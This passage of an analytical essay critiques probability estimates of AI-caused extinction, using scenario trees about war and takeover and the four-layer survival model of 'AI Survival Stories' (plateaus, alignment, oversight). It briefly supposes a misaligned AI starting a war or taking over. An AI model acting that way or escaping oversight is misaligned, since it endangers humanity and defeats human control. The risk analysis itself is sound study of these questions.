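The tree shows how often war and AI takeover happen together, but preventing a war might not lower the chance of takeover to its peacetime level. The hostility that would have caused the war might still push governments to deploy dangerous AI, or a misaligned AI that would have started the war might take over without one. If preventing the wars lowered the chance of takeover in those futures from 15% to only 12%, rather than to the peacetime 8%, it would remove 0.64 percentage points of extinction risk instead of 1.04.

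Trees also can't show what their makers have left out. The example assumes that extinction requires a war or a takeover, but an engineered pandemic could cause it in peacetime. A 1% chance of extinction in the last two rows would add about 0.74 percentage points to the total. The example also groups all great-power wars together, though a month-long naval war is very different from an exchange of thousands of warheads. A treaty that halved the number of wars by preventing only the small ones might barely reduce direct extinction risk.

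Adding branches for these cases would make the tree more complete, but each would need another guess. Splitting a hard question into parts helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole. It is less clear that anyone knows more about the chance of a unipolar outcome after a slow takeoff and mild competition than about the chance of an AI catastrophe. According to the post, several reviewers of a 2022 argument about AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same chain of steps, yet their estimates differed by about six orders of magnitude.

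Single numbers also leave out the possibility that several guesses are wrong in the same direction. The post notes that using one value for each input ruled out a proper analysis of uncertainty. Its 5.7% comes from multiplying 26% by 22%. If the inputs were instead equally likely to be 10% and 10%, or 42% and 34%, their averages would still be 26% and 22%, but the average risk would be about 7.6%, because the high values occur together. The correct average could likewise be higher than the product of the averages if people who are pessimistic about whether a catastrophe will happen are also pessimistic about recovery.

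The decimal places in these results are useful only for checking the arithmetic. Tamay notes that Metaculus has a good record on events months or a few years ahead, but that there is little evidence of similar skill over decades. The difference between 5.7% and 6.0% isn't meaningful when a different version of the same Metaculus forecast would lower both to about 2%. The tree is much more useful for seeing which disagreements matter. In the war example, moving from the second row of the sensitivity table to the fourth adds more than two points, so research into how war changes takeover risk would be more useful than a more precise estimate of the chance of war.

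### Counting the ways humanity survives

Most estimates start by describing how humanity might be destroyed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save it. They argue that humanity has four main ways to survive very powerful AI:

- Technical plateau: science never gets far enough to build AI that could destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans it.
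- Alignment: people build it, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people build dangerous AI, but reliably detect and disable it.

They treat these as layers of protection, so destruction requires all four to fail. Each failure is conditional on the ones before it:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

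If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The paper gives several other examples, in which each percentage is the chance that a layer works:

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
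| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |

The paper also says that someone who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working should put the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower end should be about 32%, since the chance of all four layers failing is 0.75⁴, or 0.316. It would be 24% only if each layer had a 30% chance of working.

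Cappelen and colleagues argue that this approach requires optimists to explain which layer will work. Their case against each layer is reasonable. Millions of AIs no smarter than people might be enough to threaten humanity, so a plateau below superintelligence may not help. A ban has to hold even though each country would like the benefits of breaking it. AI with harmless goals could still compete with people for scarce resources. Oversight has to keep working for a very long time, since even a 0.1% yearly risk of destruction adds up to about 63% over 1,000 years.

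That last argument depends on the paper's unusually long time frame of a few thousand years, so the paper's results aren't comparable with forecasts for 2100. Its definition of "existential risk" also includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Even if its 6.25% figure is correct, it is therefore an upper limit on the probability of extinction through AI.

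Listing routes to destruction underestimates the risk if one is forgotten, while listing ways to survive overestimates it. For example, adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6.25%. Using both methods is therefore a useful check, although agreement between them would be weak evidence if the same person had guessed all the inputs.

The survival method accounts for war less well than a scenario tree with a separate branch for it. If states with perfectly obedient AI destroyed each other, alignment would have worked in the paper's sense, because the AI's goals hadn't led it to destroy humanity. The calculation would therefore count the outcome as survival even if everyone had died.

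War could also weaken several layers at once. Suppose technical plateau has a 50% chance of working regardless of war, while each of the other three layers has a 50% chance in peacetime and a 30% chance during a war. The chance of destruction is then 6.25% in peace and about 17% in war. With a 20% chance of war, the overall figure is 8.4%, so war adds about 2.2 percentage points. The method can capture this effect, but only if whoever estimates each layer considers war.

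War could also reduce takeover risk without destroying any factories, by leading governments to ban more powerful AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues think AI accidents might persuade governments to do this, and that larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely. A small war started by an automated system's mistake could be such an accident. But it would lead to a ban only if people agreed that AI was responsible and that a simple fix wouldn't prevent another. Two governments that had just fought would be more likely to blame each other than AI, and each would have a new reason to want better military AI.
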